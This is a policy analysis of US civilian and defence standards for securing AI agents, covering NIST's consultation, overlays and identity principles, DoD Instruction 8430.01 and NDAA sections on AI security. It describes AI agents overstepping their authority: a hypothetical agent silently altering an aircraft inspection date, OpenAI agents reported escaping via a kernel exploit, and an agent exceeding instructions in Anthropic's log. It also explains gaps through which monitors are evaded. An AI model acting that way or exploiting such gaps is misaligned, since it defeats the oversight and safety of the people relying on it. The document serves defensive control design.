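The work began on 8 January 2026, when NIST (2026) published a request for information on securing systems that can plan and take autonomous actions affecting the real world. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the consultation, which closed on 9 March. In February, CAISI launched the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (NIST, 2026), which covers support for industry standards, support for open protocols, and research on agent identity and security evaluation. The initiative sets no requirements, and the guidelines it is meant to produce are voluntary.

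A separate NIST project covers how a computer system identifies the agent making a request and determines what that agent may do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), an initial public draft, proposes a demonstration of how existing identity standards could apply to agents. One of its questions is whether an agent should keep one identity or receive a new one for each task, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

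NIST published ten design principles on its blog on 27 October, drawing on more than 600 responses to that draft. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the principles call for minimal, temporary access and for records that the agent cannot alter. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST concedes that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten. It has yet to publish the final product, a practice guide with working examples.

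The overlays matter most for code execution, because they would connect AI agents to the catalogue that agencies must already use. They are also late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft of one overlay in late 2025, but in January 2026 its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) set out a series of five volumes, with drafts of the first two due by the end of June and all five due to be final in 2027. The fifth volume is to cover single agents and groups of agents. Digital Health Insights cites coding assistants as an example of single agents.

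On 2 December 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still had only an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications. It listed both agent overlays as proposed.

| Work | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Control catalogue, SP 800-53 | Final |
| Request for information on agents | Closed, with a published summary of responses |
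| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Programme of work, sets no requirements |
| Identity and authorization paper | Initial public draft |
| Ten principles for agent identity | Published on NIST's blog, not a standard |
| Practice guide on agent identity | Planned |
| Overlay for predictive AI | Outline for discussion |
| Overlays for single and multiple agents | Planned |
| Incident practices for training and evaluation | Published, voluntary |
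| Incident guide, SP 800-61 | Final since 2025, update for AI planned |

An agency that wants to authorise a coding agent now therefore has to tailor the baselines itself. It can add AC-25 or SC-18(5), but the baselines do not call for either control.

### What respondents asked for

In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a Technology Policy Institute digest, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted more than 80 substantive responses to the January request. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing catalogue and frameworks instead of starting a new system of rules. Amazon, Microsoft and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology all took this view. NIST's own summary also reports wide agreement that established security practices still apply but need adapting.

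Several respondents wanted at least one layer of *deterministic enforcement* outside the model. In such a layer, ordinary software makes the decision, and the same request under the same rules and conditions always gets the same answer. Those named in the digest are the search company Perplexity, the security companies Elastic and CrowdStrike, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Some respondents cited research in support, in which adaptive attacks beat defences against prompt injection more than 90% of the time. In its October principles, NIST also calls for deterministic access decisions and states that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

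A deterministic layer can still be wrong every time. For example, a rule that blocks "rm" never stops an agent from deleting files with Python. But an assessor can read the rule and reproduce its result, which isn't possible with a model whose verdict may vary.

A layer of fixed rules also can't judge an action's purpose. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* calls for a way to detect and stop an agent that departs from its authorised purpose even though its credentials are valid. A fixed rule can do this only when there is a recorded authorisation to check against, such as the work order for changing an inspection date. Other cases need a person or a detector. An agency may reasonably want both fixed rules and these other checks, but it shouldn't accept evidence that one works as evidence that the other does.

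Respondents proposed different levels of isolation. Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued for virtual machines over containers because containers share the host's kernel. The kernel escape at OpenAI four months later supports this argument, although Cognition has a commercial interest in what NIST decides.

Researchers at Princeton University argued that agents in critical infrastructure need a reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, well above what today's agents achieve. At 1,000 tasks a day, 99.9% reliability means one failure a day, and 99.999% means about one every 100 days. In a separate comment to NIST, Princeton University researchers drew on tests of 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, using 12 measures of reliability. They call the findings preliminary.

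A reliability threshold is useful because a system can fail it, but the number means little until NIST defines what counts as a task and what counts as a failure. The threshold also measures average performance, so an agent could meet it and still follow every malicious instruction it read, if those instructions were rare enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) treats resistance to prompt injection and reliability as separate qualities and calls for repeatable ways to measure both.

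Trade associations mostly wanted voluntary guidance without detailed prescriptions. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, warned that rules written for one type of AI can cause harm when applied to another. ACT, an association of app developers, added that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small ones. This concern is practical because the term "agent" is broad. Anthropic (2026) told NIST that the term has no settled definition, which it saw as partly a healthy sign in a young field. But an overlay needs some boundary so that an agency can tell whether it covers, for example, a spreadsheet with a chatbot.

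The choice between voluntary and binding rules may matter less than the associations hope, because Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a NIST standard as a measure of reasonable care, and agencies and insurers to write it into their terms. They also note that several companies are promoting their own designs for agent identity. The company whose design NIST chose would gain a lasting advantage.

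### When an authorised agent causes the harm

Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that the government's definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. The main definition, from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, covers events that endanger information or systems without lawful authority, as well as violations of law or security policy.

Suppose the engineer's agency has given the agent write access to correct spelling mistakes, and the agent changes an inspection date to make its report tidier. The agent logged in with its own credentials and used a permission it had. The change counts as an incident only if a policy forbids it, and the agency may never have written one. If it doesn't count, staff may have no duty to report it or keep the evidence.

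In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) introduced a new category, the "SI control incident", in a list of ten voluntary practices. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, such an incident happens when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies may be implicit, so the changed inspection date could qualify even without a written rule against it.

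"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker directed. If a hostile remark in a maintenance record led the agent to change the date, the event would not be a control incident, though it might well be a conventional one. Staff must therefore know the cause before they can classify the event, so they need a record of what the agent read as well as what it did. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga criticises the exclusion. He also objects that the practices list four layers to monitor (model, runtime, host and network) but omit identity, including the tokens through which an agent acts.

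The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to those that use them. Much of the advice addresses the kind of failure that let OpenAI's agents escape in July. Operators should expect agents to find misconfigurations. They should route network access through a monitored gateway with a strict allowlist and keep agents away from the logs. After an incident, they should confirm that the monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting, and show that the repaired controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions.

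NIST also plans to revise its general incident guide. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST has set no deadlines. Participants in a May workshop that informed the plan warned that disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent with access to several services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They recommended also restricting the agent's permissions. For the maintenance agent, that means revoking its token for the records service as well as shutting down its virtual machine.

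### Allied and European guidance

CISA, the NSA and the FBI also published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) with cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends running models in hardened containers or virtual machines, limiting network traffic with allowlists, and checking signatures and hashes. It also warns against running an imported model in an organisation's working environment before inspecting it. Most of these measures protect the model and the computers around it. The advice on isolation also applies to generated scripts, but the guidance doesn't explain how to decide which scripts may run.

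EN 304 223, a standard from the European standards body ETSI, sets out 13 principles covering the whole life of an AI system. It distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). It requires that an AI system have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and that operators log system and user actions. An assessor can compare the system's permissions with its tasks and check that the logs exist. As with NIST's SI-4, though, an operator could meet the logging requirement by fully logging a forbidden action without preventing it. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

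All three approaches include isolation, limited permissions and monitoring. The US process adds an authorization to operate, in which a named official must accept the risk of one particular system. That official needs claims about the system that are specific enough to test.

### Rewriting a vague requirement

If the agency's contract for the maintenance agent required the supplier to "monitor for and prevent unapproved code execution", the supplier could satisfy that wording with an allowlist that includes Python, or with a detector that blocks most harmful scripts. The wording does not specify what makes code unapproved, which actions the monitor must check, or how the agency would find out that the supplier had failed.

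The agency can replace the phrase with four claims.

Under this policy, a script that the agent writes may read a copy of the pump records and create files in the report folder. It may not write anywhere else, start a program that is not on the attached list, or open a network connection.

The policy defines "unapproved" by what a script does and, for any program the script starts, by which program it is. It does not consider the script's purpose, so the contract should state that the policy does not prevent a misleading report.

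**Coverage.** The monitor allows or blocks every file write, program start and connection attempt by these scripts before it takes effect. Every such action that a separate sensor detects during a five-day trial has a matching decision in the monitor's log.

The agency can calculate the coverage figure from the two logs:

coverage = actions with a matching decision / all relevant actions that the sensor recorded

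If the sensor records 40,000 relevant actions and the monitor's log has decisions for 39,200 of them, coverage is 98%. The reason the other 800 actions are missing from the log matters more than the percentage. If they all come from one background process that any script can start, the supplier would have to close that route and repeat the trial. Since scripts may not use every route in five days, the supplier should also go through the 15 paths that Toyoda and colleagues list and mark each one as checked, closed or open, and the contract would allow no open paths.

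Each task is isolated in a new virtual machine with a read-only copy of the records and no network card or credentials. The host deletes the machine after ten minutes. No other system runs files from the report folder.

The last sentence deals with the nightly chart job. It binds the agency as well as the supplier, because the agency owns that job.

A team that doesn't work for the supplier tests the system before first use and after any change to the runtime, policy or sandbox. The team attempts 60 forbidden actions, four for each of the 15 paths. To pass, the system must prevent every action from taking effect, log every attempt, and alert the engineer on duty within five minutes. No script may start while the monitor is switched off. The agent must also complete at least 195 of 200 ordinary reports, so the supplier can't pass by blocking everything.

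NIST's assessment method of reading documents, interviewing staff and testing then gives the assessor something definite to do for each claim.

| Claim | What the assessor does | What the assessor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor enforces the written policy | Compares the text with the loaded rules and tries each one | Yes, for the rules tried |
| The monitor checks every relevant action | Compares its log with the sensor's during a trial | Yes, for the routes and period of the trial |
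| The virtual machine has no network card or credentials | Reads its configuration and searches a running machine | Yes, for that configuration |
| No other system runs the agent's files | Lists scheduled jobs and other readers of the folder, then plants a harmless test script | Yes, for the systems found |
| The 60 forbidden actions fail | Watches or repeats the test | Yes, for those 60 actions |
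| No unapproved code will ever run | Nothing short of a proof that covers the whole system | No |
| The agent never acts for a purpose nobody authorised | Measures a detector's errors on a sample | No, only an estimated rate |

Passing all 60 chosen actions does not establish a statistical limit on the failure rate, but the assessor can reject a supplier who fails even one, which the original wording would hardly have allowed. The policy and the monitor together correspond to CM-7(5) and AC-25, and the virtual machine corresponds to CM-7(6) and SC-18(5), so the agency can enter all of this in its security plan without waiting for an overlay.

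If the agency also buys a detector to estimate a script's purpose, the detector needs a separate test with a stated miss rate and false alarm rate, so that the official who signs the authorization knows what risk they are accepting. These test results go out of date sooner than evidence that the virtual machine is isolated. When the supplier replaces the language model, the virtual machine still has no network card, but a detector tested on the old model's scripts may perform differently on the new model's. The contract should therefore require the supplier to report each new model version before the agency's agents start using it.

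## Standards for military systems

The US Department of Defense (DoD), like civilian agencies, requires its AI systems to have an authorization to operate. Congress passes laws that order the department to write AI security policies. The department issues binding instructions to its organisations, along with guidance they may adapt.

Suppose the maintenance office is on an air base, and its agent analyses hydraulic pumps on military transport aircraft. Staff there want to know whether following any of these texts would stop the agent's script from changing an inspection date, and how an assessor could check.

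### What Congress ordered for fiscal 2026

The annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets US defence policy and authorises spending. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe it as one of the few bills that Congress must pass each year, which makes it a useful way to pass AI legislation. They count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal 2026. Many are meant to speed up the Department of Defense's adoption of AI, while others require standards for its use.

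The main provision on AI security is section 1512. Under U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the secretary of defense had 180 days from the act's enactment on 18 December 2025, or until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI. The policy must address:

- security threats specific to AI, including hostile model files, prompt injection, supply-chain attacks and jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its restrictions)
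- security measures throughout a system's life
- the adoption of frameworks that industry recognises
- standards for governance, testing, auditing and monitoring
- training for the department's workforce

Several of the named threats, including hostile model files and prompt injection, can cause unapproved code to run. The list doesn't mention an agent that oversteps its task without any attacker involved, although the word "including" allows the department to add this.

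The section's wording on testing and monitoring is narrower. The standards must protect AI systems "against corruption and unauthorized manipulation", which means protecting the agent from other people. If an agent changes an inspection date without being told to, just to make its report tidier, nobody has manipulated the agent. The department could therefore satisfy this part of section 1512 without limiting what an agent may do to the records it can access.

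The word "unauthorized" appears twice in section 1512, once in the phrase about manipulation and once in a reference to "unauthorized artificial intelligence software", which would include a chatbot that staff use without permission. An approved agent that runs an unapproved script fits neither phrase well, and the section does not contain the terms "arbitrary code" or "unauthorized code".

The U.S. Congress also ordered a review of the department's AI security practices, with a report due by 31 August 2026. The report must analyse whether commercial "runtime capabilities" could help defend the department's AI systems. This is the closest section 1512 comes to requiring a runtime monitor, but it does not require the department to install such products.

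#### Whether the department met the deadlines

Two of the department's documents resemble the policy that was due in June, but neither is evidence that the department met the deadline. Instruction 8430.01, on software, took effect on 8 September 2026, 84 days after the deadline. Its statement of purpose cites authorities other than the act, and its rules on AI in software development don't mention prompt injection or hostile model files. The department's guide to AI security risks covers more of the required subjects, but the July 2025 version predates the act by five months.

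The report due in August is harder for outsiders to check, because the act requires the department to send it to the armed services committees of both chambers but doesn't require publication.

#### Contracts, model assessments and sandboxes

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises the act's other AI provisions, including section 1513, which directs the department to develop physical and cybersecurity requirements for buying AI systems. This could matter more to a supplier than the department-wide policy in section 1512, which binds the department, because a supplier has to meet the terms of its contract. The effect on unapproved code depends on those terms. A clause that requires "appropriate monitoring" would leave the base with the same problem as the vague civilian contract.

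Section 1533 creates a team to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the department's ethical principles for AI. A model's assessment may not carry over to an agent built on it. A model that is harmless in a runtime with only fixed tools can be dangerous in one that provides a shell and the engineer's password. For the air base, the framework would need to cover the model, runtime and permissions together.

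Section 1534 sets up a task force that must write standard requirements for AI sandboxes, which are used for experimentation, training and development. The research service describes them as isolated and controlled computing environments. The base could test its pump agent in such a sandbox before using it, but the sandbox would not limit the agent once it runs on the base's own network with access to real records. However, the department could apply the same technical requirements, such as network limits, to operational agents.

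Another provision, section 1532, bans AI systems that come from certain companies and countries, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, but allows case-by-case waivers. An assessor can check compliance by finding out who made the model, but a permitted model can still write a script that changes an inspection date.

The research service's summary of section 1512 lists counterfeit parts and data poisoning among the risks that the policy must address, but neither term appears in the section's enacted text. A compliance plan should therefore start from the statute.

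### AI-written code as "unverified input"

DoW Instruction 8430.01, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), contains the department's most specific rules on AI-generated code. DoW stands for Department of War, the department's secondary name. The instruction binds the military services and the department's other organisations and covers almost all of their software. It excludes software developed with research or prototype funding until it moves into acquisition or operational use. If the base's agent began as a prototype with such funding, these rules might not apply until engineers started to rely on it.

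The instruction classifies AI-generated code as "unverified input". Careful programmers check data that comes from outside a program, such as a name typed into a web form, because the person who entered it may have made a mistake or may be an attacker. Likewise, a team should not trust a script merely because an approved model wrote it. The developers remain fully accountable for the code's security and function.

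Several duties follow:

1. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to security or safety.
2. All AI-generated code, including scripts and automated tests, must go through the same or similar review and security testing as code that people write.
3. Before code joins a *codebase*, the collected source code of a product, the team must have reviewed it for seven kinds of problem. These include security vulnerabilities, logical errors and licence obligations.
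4. Teams that develop the department's proprietary software may use only AI tools that have passed its formal cybersecurity approval.
5. Teams must record which models and versions they used to generate or test software.

An assessor can check most of these duties, for instance by picking 50 AI-generated changes from a project's version history and asking who reviewed each one, what they looked for and which model wrote it. If nobody can answer these questions for a change, the team has failed to follow the instruction in that case. Recording the model version also helps because, as Yang found, a team may not receive the version it requested.

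Checking whether a reviewer read the code is harder. A log entry can show that someone clicked "approve", but Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands showed how little attention people may pay when they click. The instruction's rules on AI also don't require the reviewer to be independent of the developer. A department component that wants stronger evidence could occasionally insert a harmless but obviously wrong change and count how many reviewers reject it.

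DoW Instruction 8430.01 also bars staff from entering non-public information into a generative AI service unless the service runs on the department's own information systems and the department has approved it. The records that the maintenance agent reads therefore stay inside the department instead of going to an outside vendor's servers, although they may still reach people who have no need to read them.

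### Code that an agent runs at once

The instruction's rule about reviewing code before it joins a codebase works best when there is time between writing the code and using it. For example, a developer might ask a coding agent to add a search function to the base's maintenance software. The agent writes the code on Monday, a colleague reviews it on Tuesday, and the new version goes into use the following week.

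The pump script has no such waiting period, because the runtime starts Python a second after the maintenance agent writes the script. The script is never added to a codebase, and the office may delete it after reading the table.

| | New search function | Pump-analysis script |
|---|---|---|
| Time between writing and first use | About a week | About a second |
| Joins a codebase | Yes | No |
| Review before use under Instruction 8430.01 | Required | Unclear |
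| Most practical protection | Review and testing | Isolation and runtime monitoring |

The instruction is unclear about whether and when the pump script must be reviewed. One sentence covers "all code" that AI suggests or generates, explicitly including scripts, while the next requires the detailed review before code is "integrated into a codebase". An official could conclude from the first sentence that someone must review every pump script, or from the second that there is no deadline for reviewing them.

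Reviewing every script would take a lot of work. If engineers ask 50 questions a day and each question produces a dozen scripts, the base has 600 scripts to review each day. At five minutes each, that takes 50 hours, or more than six people working full time. The engineers would also have to wait for their answers.

The instruction also requires all software that operates on the department's networks to have machine-readable evidence of its components, the integrity of its build process and its security. An agent runtime could automatically produce some of this evidence for a forty-line script by recording the script's hash, the model version and the libraries the script loads. Evidence of security is harder to produce because no scanner can judge every script correctly.

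The duty to have a person approve safety-critical changes may not help either, because the instruction's wording covers changes to what software does, not changes to data. The eight extra lines in "pumps.py" change a date in a record and leave the maintenance software as it was, yet the altered date could keep an unsafe aircraft in service.

Software teams have the same problem on a smaller scale, because a coding agent usually runs its code and tests on the developer's computer or a test server before anyone reviews them. The instruction protects some of these machines. It treats automated build and test systems as critical infrastructure, which the department's organisations must authorise, monitor and protect. It also requires adversarial security testing of those systems and their code repositories. These duties can limit the damage from a malicious test that nobody reviewed.

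DoD's playbook for AI code generation describes safe ways to use such tools and to validate their output before it enters the department's software pipelines. It gives some attention to newer agent platforms, but its main subject is again code that will go into a product.

The department could close the gap with one more rule:

> AI-written code that no person has reviewed may run only in an environment that restricts it to a written list of files, programs, network connections and credentials.

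An assessor could read the list, search the environment for anything that isn't on it, and try some forbidden actions. The rule would also apply to a coding agent that tests its own work. It would not require anyone to read 600 scripts a day, and the air base could adopt it without waiting for a new instruction.

### Guidance that leaves the choice of controls open

The department's AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide is meant to help officials choose security controls for AI systems. DoD (2025) describes the contents of version 2 as guidance and best practices. The guide is based on the same kind of process that civilian agencies use, but with controls from CNSSI 1253, an instruction for national security systems. The department applies those controls to all of its systems, including those that are not national security systems.

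For the pump agent, the base would follow much the same steps as a civilian agency, from rating the possible harm to getting a decision from an authorizing official. When choosing controls, it would also consult the guide's tables, which link threats at each stage of an AI system's life to suggested controls. If the base departed from the standard set of controls, it would explain why in the security plan.

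The guide lets "stakeholders" decide which suggestions are appropriate and feasible, and each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk. Tailoring does not allow an organisation to skip steps or accept unmanageable risks, and every system still needs an assessment and an authorization. But two air bases could both follow the guide correctly even if one isolated each script in a virtual machine and the other relied on a detector and a log.

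This flexibility causes a problem for Instruction 8430.01, which limits software teams to AI tools developed with "AI cybersecurity requirements as defined in" the tailoring guide. That wording implies fixed requirements, but version 2 of the guide largely suggests controls to choose from. Two suppliers could build their tools around entirely different sets of five controls and both claim to comply. Unless a later version of the guide is stricter, the department would have to name the controls it considers essential before an assessor could reject a tool for lacking them.

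The guide's threat tables rely heavily on ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the research organisation MITRE. Attack catalogues are a good source for threats such as prompt injection, but they are less likely to cover an agent that exceeds its instructions while trying to help, as in the cases from Anthropic's internal log. So the base should add that threat itself.

The guide also covers *inheritance*, in which a system meets a requirement with a control that another system provides. For example, the pump agent might inherit the base's firewall and central log. This saves work and can be sound, but an inherited control covers the agent only if the agent's actions pass through it. A central log that records network traffic would miss a script that changes a date on a local disk, even if the security plan lists the log as the agent's monitoring control.

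DoD's guide also does not apply retroactively to existing systems. Organisations should apply it in their annual control reviews and when they upgrade a system, where feasible. Suppose the base adds an agent to maintenance software that it authorised in 2023. This may count as an upgrade, but the software could previously run only code its developers had written, and now it can run anything the model writes. The official who authorised the old system accepted a much smaller risk, so the base has good reason to seek a new authorisation.

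### Monitoring performance and monitoring actions

For each use of AI, DoW Instruction 8430.01 requires the responsible organisation to set measurable performance benchmarks, confirm before deployment that the system meets them, and monitor them continuously while the system is in operation. This kind of monitoring would not catch the eight extra lines.

A benchmark for the pump agent might require it to complete 195 of 200 reports correctly. The base could comply with the rule by monitoring that figure every week, but a script that produced an accurate report and also changed an inspection date would count as a success. To catch the change, the base needs a runtime monitor that checks file writes, or at least a daily comparison of the records with the work orders authorising changes.

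Approved AI development tools must also "allow for auditing and monitoring of their use by designated authorities". The requirement doesn't specify which actions must be monitored, whether the monitor must be able to block them, or how soon someone must respond. A tool that stores each developer's prompts for later inspection might qualify, even if it keeps no record of the programs the agent started.

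Even basic monitoring may lapse after a system goes into use. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed 10 projects in October 2026, and three officials did not know whether monitoring would continue after deployment. Ten projects are too few to estimate how common this is, but an authorizing official can check for the problem by asking who is responsible for monitoring, what its budget is and when the next review will take place. If nobody can answer these questions, the official should not count monitoring as a control.

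### What an assessor could check

A law or policy document can prevent unapproved code from running only if it leads to a rule about which code may run, a requirement for which actions a control must cover, and a way to verify both. The table shows whether the act for fiscal 2026 and the department's documents meet this test. The entries for sections 1513, 1533 and 1534 are based on the Congressional Research Service's summary.

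| Text | Rule about which code may run | Actions that a control must cover | Way to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 | Left to a later policy | Not specified | Orders standards for testing and auditing |
| Section 1513 | Left to later procurement requirements | Not specified | Not specified |
| Section 1533 | None, since it concerns models | Not specified | Orders testing procedures |
| Section 1534 | Left to later sandbox requirements | Not specified | Not specified |
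| Instruction 8430.01, rules on AI | Review before code joins a codebase | Changes to a codebase, but not an agent's actions | Review records, tests and model records |
| Tailoring guide | Chosen by each organisation | Chosen by each organisation | Normal assessment and authorization |

Gaps in the statute are to be expected, since Congress rarely writes technical rules into law and a list of system calls enacted in 2025 could be out of date by 2027. Section 1512 could still lead to a strong policy, but a weak one could also comply, because the act does not require the department to define unapproved code or measure a monitor's coverage.

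For product code, the instruction comes closest to passing the test. For the pump agent, the base would have to write the missing parts into its own security plan and contract, much as the civilian agency did with its four claims. The instruction's rules on AI do not prevent this.

### The act for fiscal 2027

Congress had not passed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027 by 3 December 2026. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), an article by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the House passed its version in July. The Senate's version got through committee but stalled because Democrats objected to overall defence spending and to the conflict with Iran. Staff from both chambers began negotiating a common text in September.

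By early December, the act's progress depended on a deal over government funding, which was due to run out on 11 December. Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (2026) reports that the act was in the final stages of negotiation and that lawmakers expected it could be attached to a stopgap funding bill. On 3 December, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step that would allow this. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that Thune believed the defence act could pass if attached to a suitable bill. Legal 500 reports that Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, was unsure whether President Trump would sign a compromise.

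A draft from a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee includes two sections on the control of AI systems. The House could still change the draft before its vote in July. Section 1501 would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the department. Section 1512 would create a framework for deploying AI models within 30 days of their public release. It has the same number as the AI security provision for fiscal 2026 but covers a different subject.

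A reporting programme can help other bases avoid the same failure, although it cannot stop a script from running. As with the civilian definitions, its value would depend on what counts as an incident. If the programme also covered near misses, the base could report that its monitor had failed to check a background process, even though no script had yet exploited the flaw. Other bases with the same monitor could then fix it.

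Deploying a model within 30 days would make prompt incident reports more valuable, because the model will have had little use elsewhere and more of its faults are likely to appear in the department's own work. It would also make the reports harder to write, because staff would have less time to learn how the model normally behaves before they had to recognise that something had gone wrong.

Holland & Knight's list of the main disputes includes spending, Iran, munitions and foreign shipbuilding, but neither section. This suggests that disagreement over AI did not cause the act's delay, though negotiators can still remove or rewrite an uncontroversial section. Representative Josh Gottheimer also proposed an amendment on security standards for AI agents, which would bind the department only if enacted.

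*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration between Congress and the department. This mistrust may make legislators more inclined to set fixed deadlines and demand reports, but a deadline for a policy does little for the air base unless someone also examines the policy's content.

### Fielding quickly or testing in depth

Supporters of rapid deployment argue that the department can't wait for certainty about tools its suppliers already use. Sandelin (2026), in *Your Defense Code Is Already AI-Generated. Now What?*, says a policy on whether to permit AI-assisted development in defence procurement is unenforceable because the code is already AI-generated. If approving a tool takes a year, some developers may use an unapproved one, which nobody monitors.

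Delay also weakens security, because an old version of a program keeps its known vulnerabilities until someone replaces it. DoW gives rapid repair as one reason for modernising software. To avoid repeated assessments, the instruction also directs authorizing officials to accept standard evidence that another organisation in the department has already produced about a software platform. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act for fiscal 2026 similarly requires mandatory timelines for officials who authorise cloud services.

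Those who want deeper assurance reply that quick approval may only mean that faults are found at the air base instead of in the test laboratory. DoD's playbook cites, as one reason for caution, that some leading developers of generative AI restrict their own engineers' use of these tools for production code. Such company rules can change quickly, so this is weak evidence about current practice. A better reason is that the instruction accepts automated tests as only "a portion" of the evidence and requires independent government teams to test periodically how an attacker might get in. Congress has also protected some of the people who do this work. Section 1507 of the act for fiscal 2026 bars the department from eliminating certain cyber assessment teams without a formal certification to Congress.

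The dispute is partly about what a tester can learn in 30 days. Suppose a test of the pump agent takes ten minutes and the base has 20 machines that run tests day and night. In 30 days, they can complete:

20 × 6 × 24 × 30 = 86,400 tests

If the agent passes every test, and the tests are independent and resemble real work, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/86,400, or about one in 28,800. At that rate, an agent doing 1,000 tasks a day would fail about once every 29 days on average. A month is long enough to run many routine tests.

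A 30-day trial may not give a skilled team enough time to learn how the new model behaves and adapt its attacks. That work depends more on people's time and ideas than on the number of machines. Some faults also appear only after long use. An agent that keeps notes from week to week can't accumulate six months of notes in 30 days, unless testers create artificial ones.

However, the evidence about isolation carries over from one model to the next. Testers can examine the virtual machine and replay a fixed set of forbidden actions before the new model exists. When the model arrives, they only need to confirm that the runtime, permissions and virtual machine have not changed. They can spend the 30 days testing the model's behaviour and any detector that checks its scripts.

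An air base can reasonably accept another base's tests of an identical virtual machine, but it can't assume that its own systems treat the agent's files in the same way. If only the accepting base has a nightly job that runs Python files from the report folder, the same agent can reach more at that base. The authorizing official there needs local evidence about every system that reads the agent's output.

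False alarms also do more harm in military use. According to DoD's tailoring guide, AI systems have availability requirements because they may supply timely information during operations. Suppose a deployed unit loses its connection to the server that runs the detector. If the runtime refuses every action until the connection returns, the unit loses the agent when it may need it most, but if the runtime allows everything, an enemy can disable the control by cutting the connection.

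A limit enforced on the unit's own computer avoids this choice for many actions. For example, a virtual machine without a network card works the same with or without a connection to headquarters. While offline, the unit could let the agent keep reading local records and writing reports, but hold any change to an original record until the detector or a supervisor is available again. The base would have to set these rules in advance and test them by disconnecting the detector during a trial.

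The same approach would let the department test agents more thoroughly before giving them broader permissions. Within 30 days of its release, a new model could analyse a read-only copy of the pump records inside a virtual machine that testers had already examined. The department could withhold permission to change inspection dates until an independent team had spent longer trying to misuse the model.
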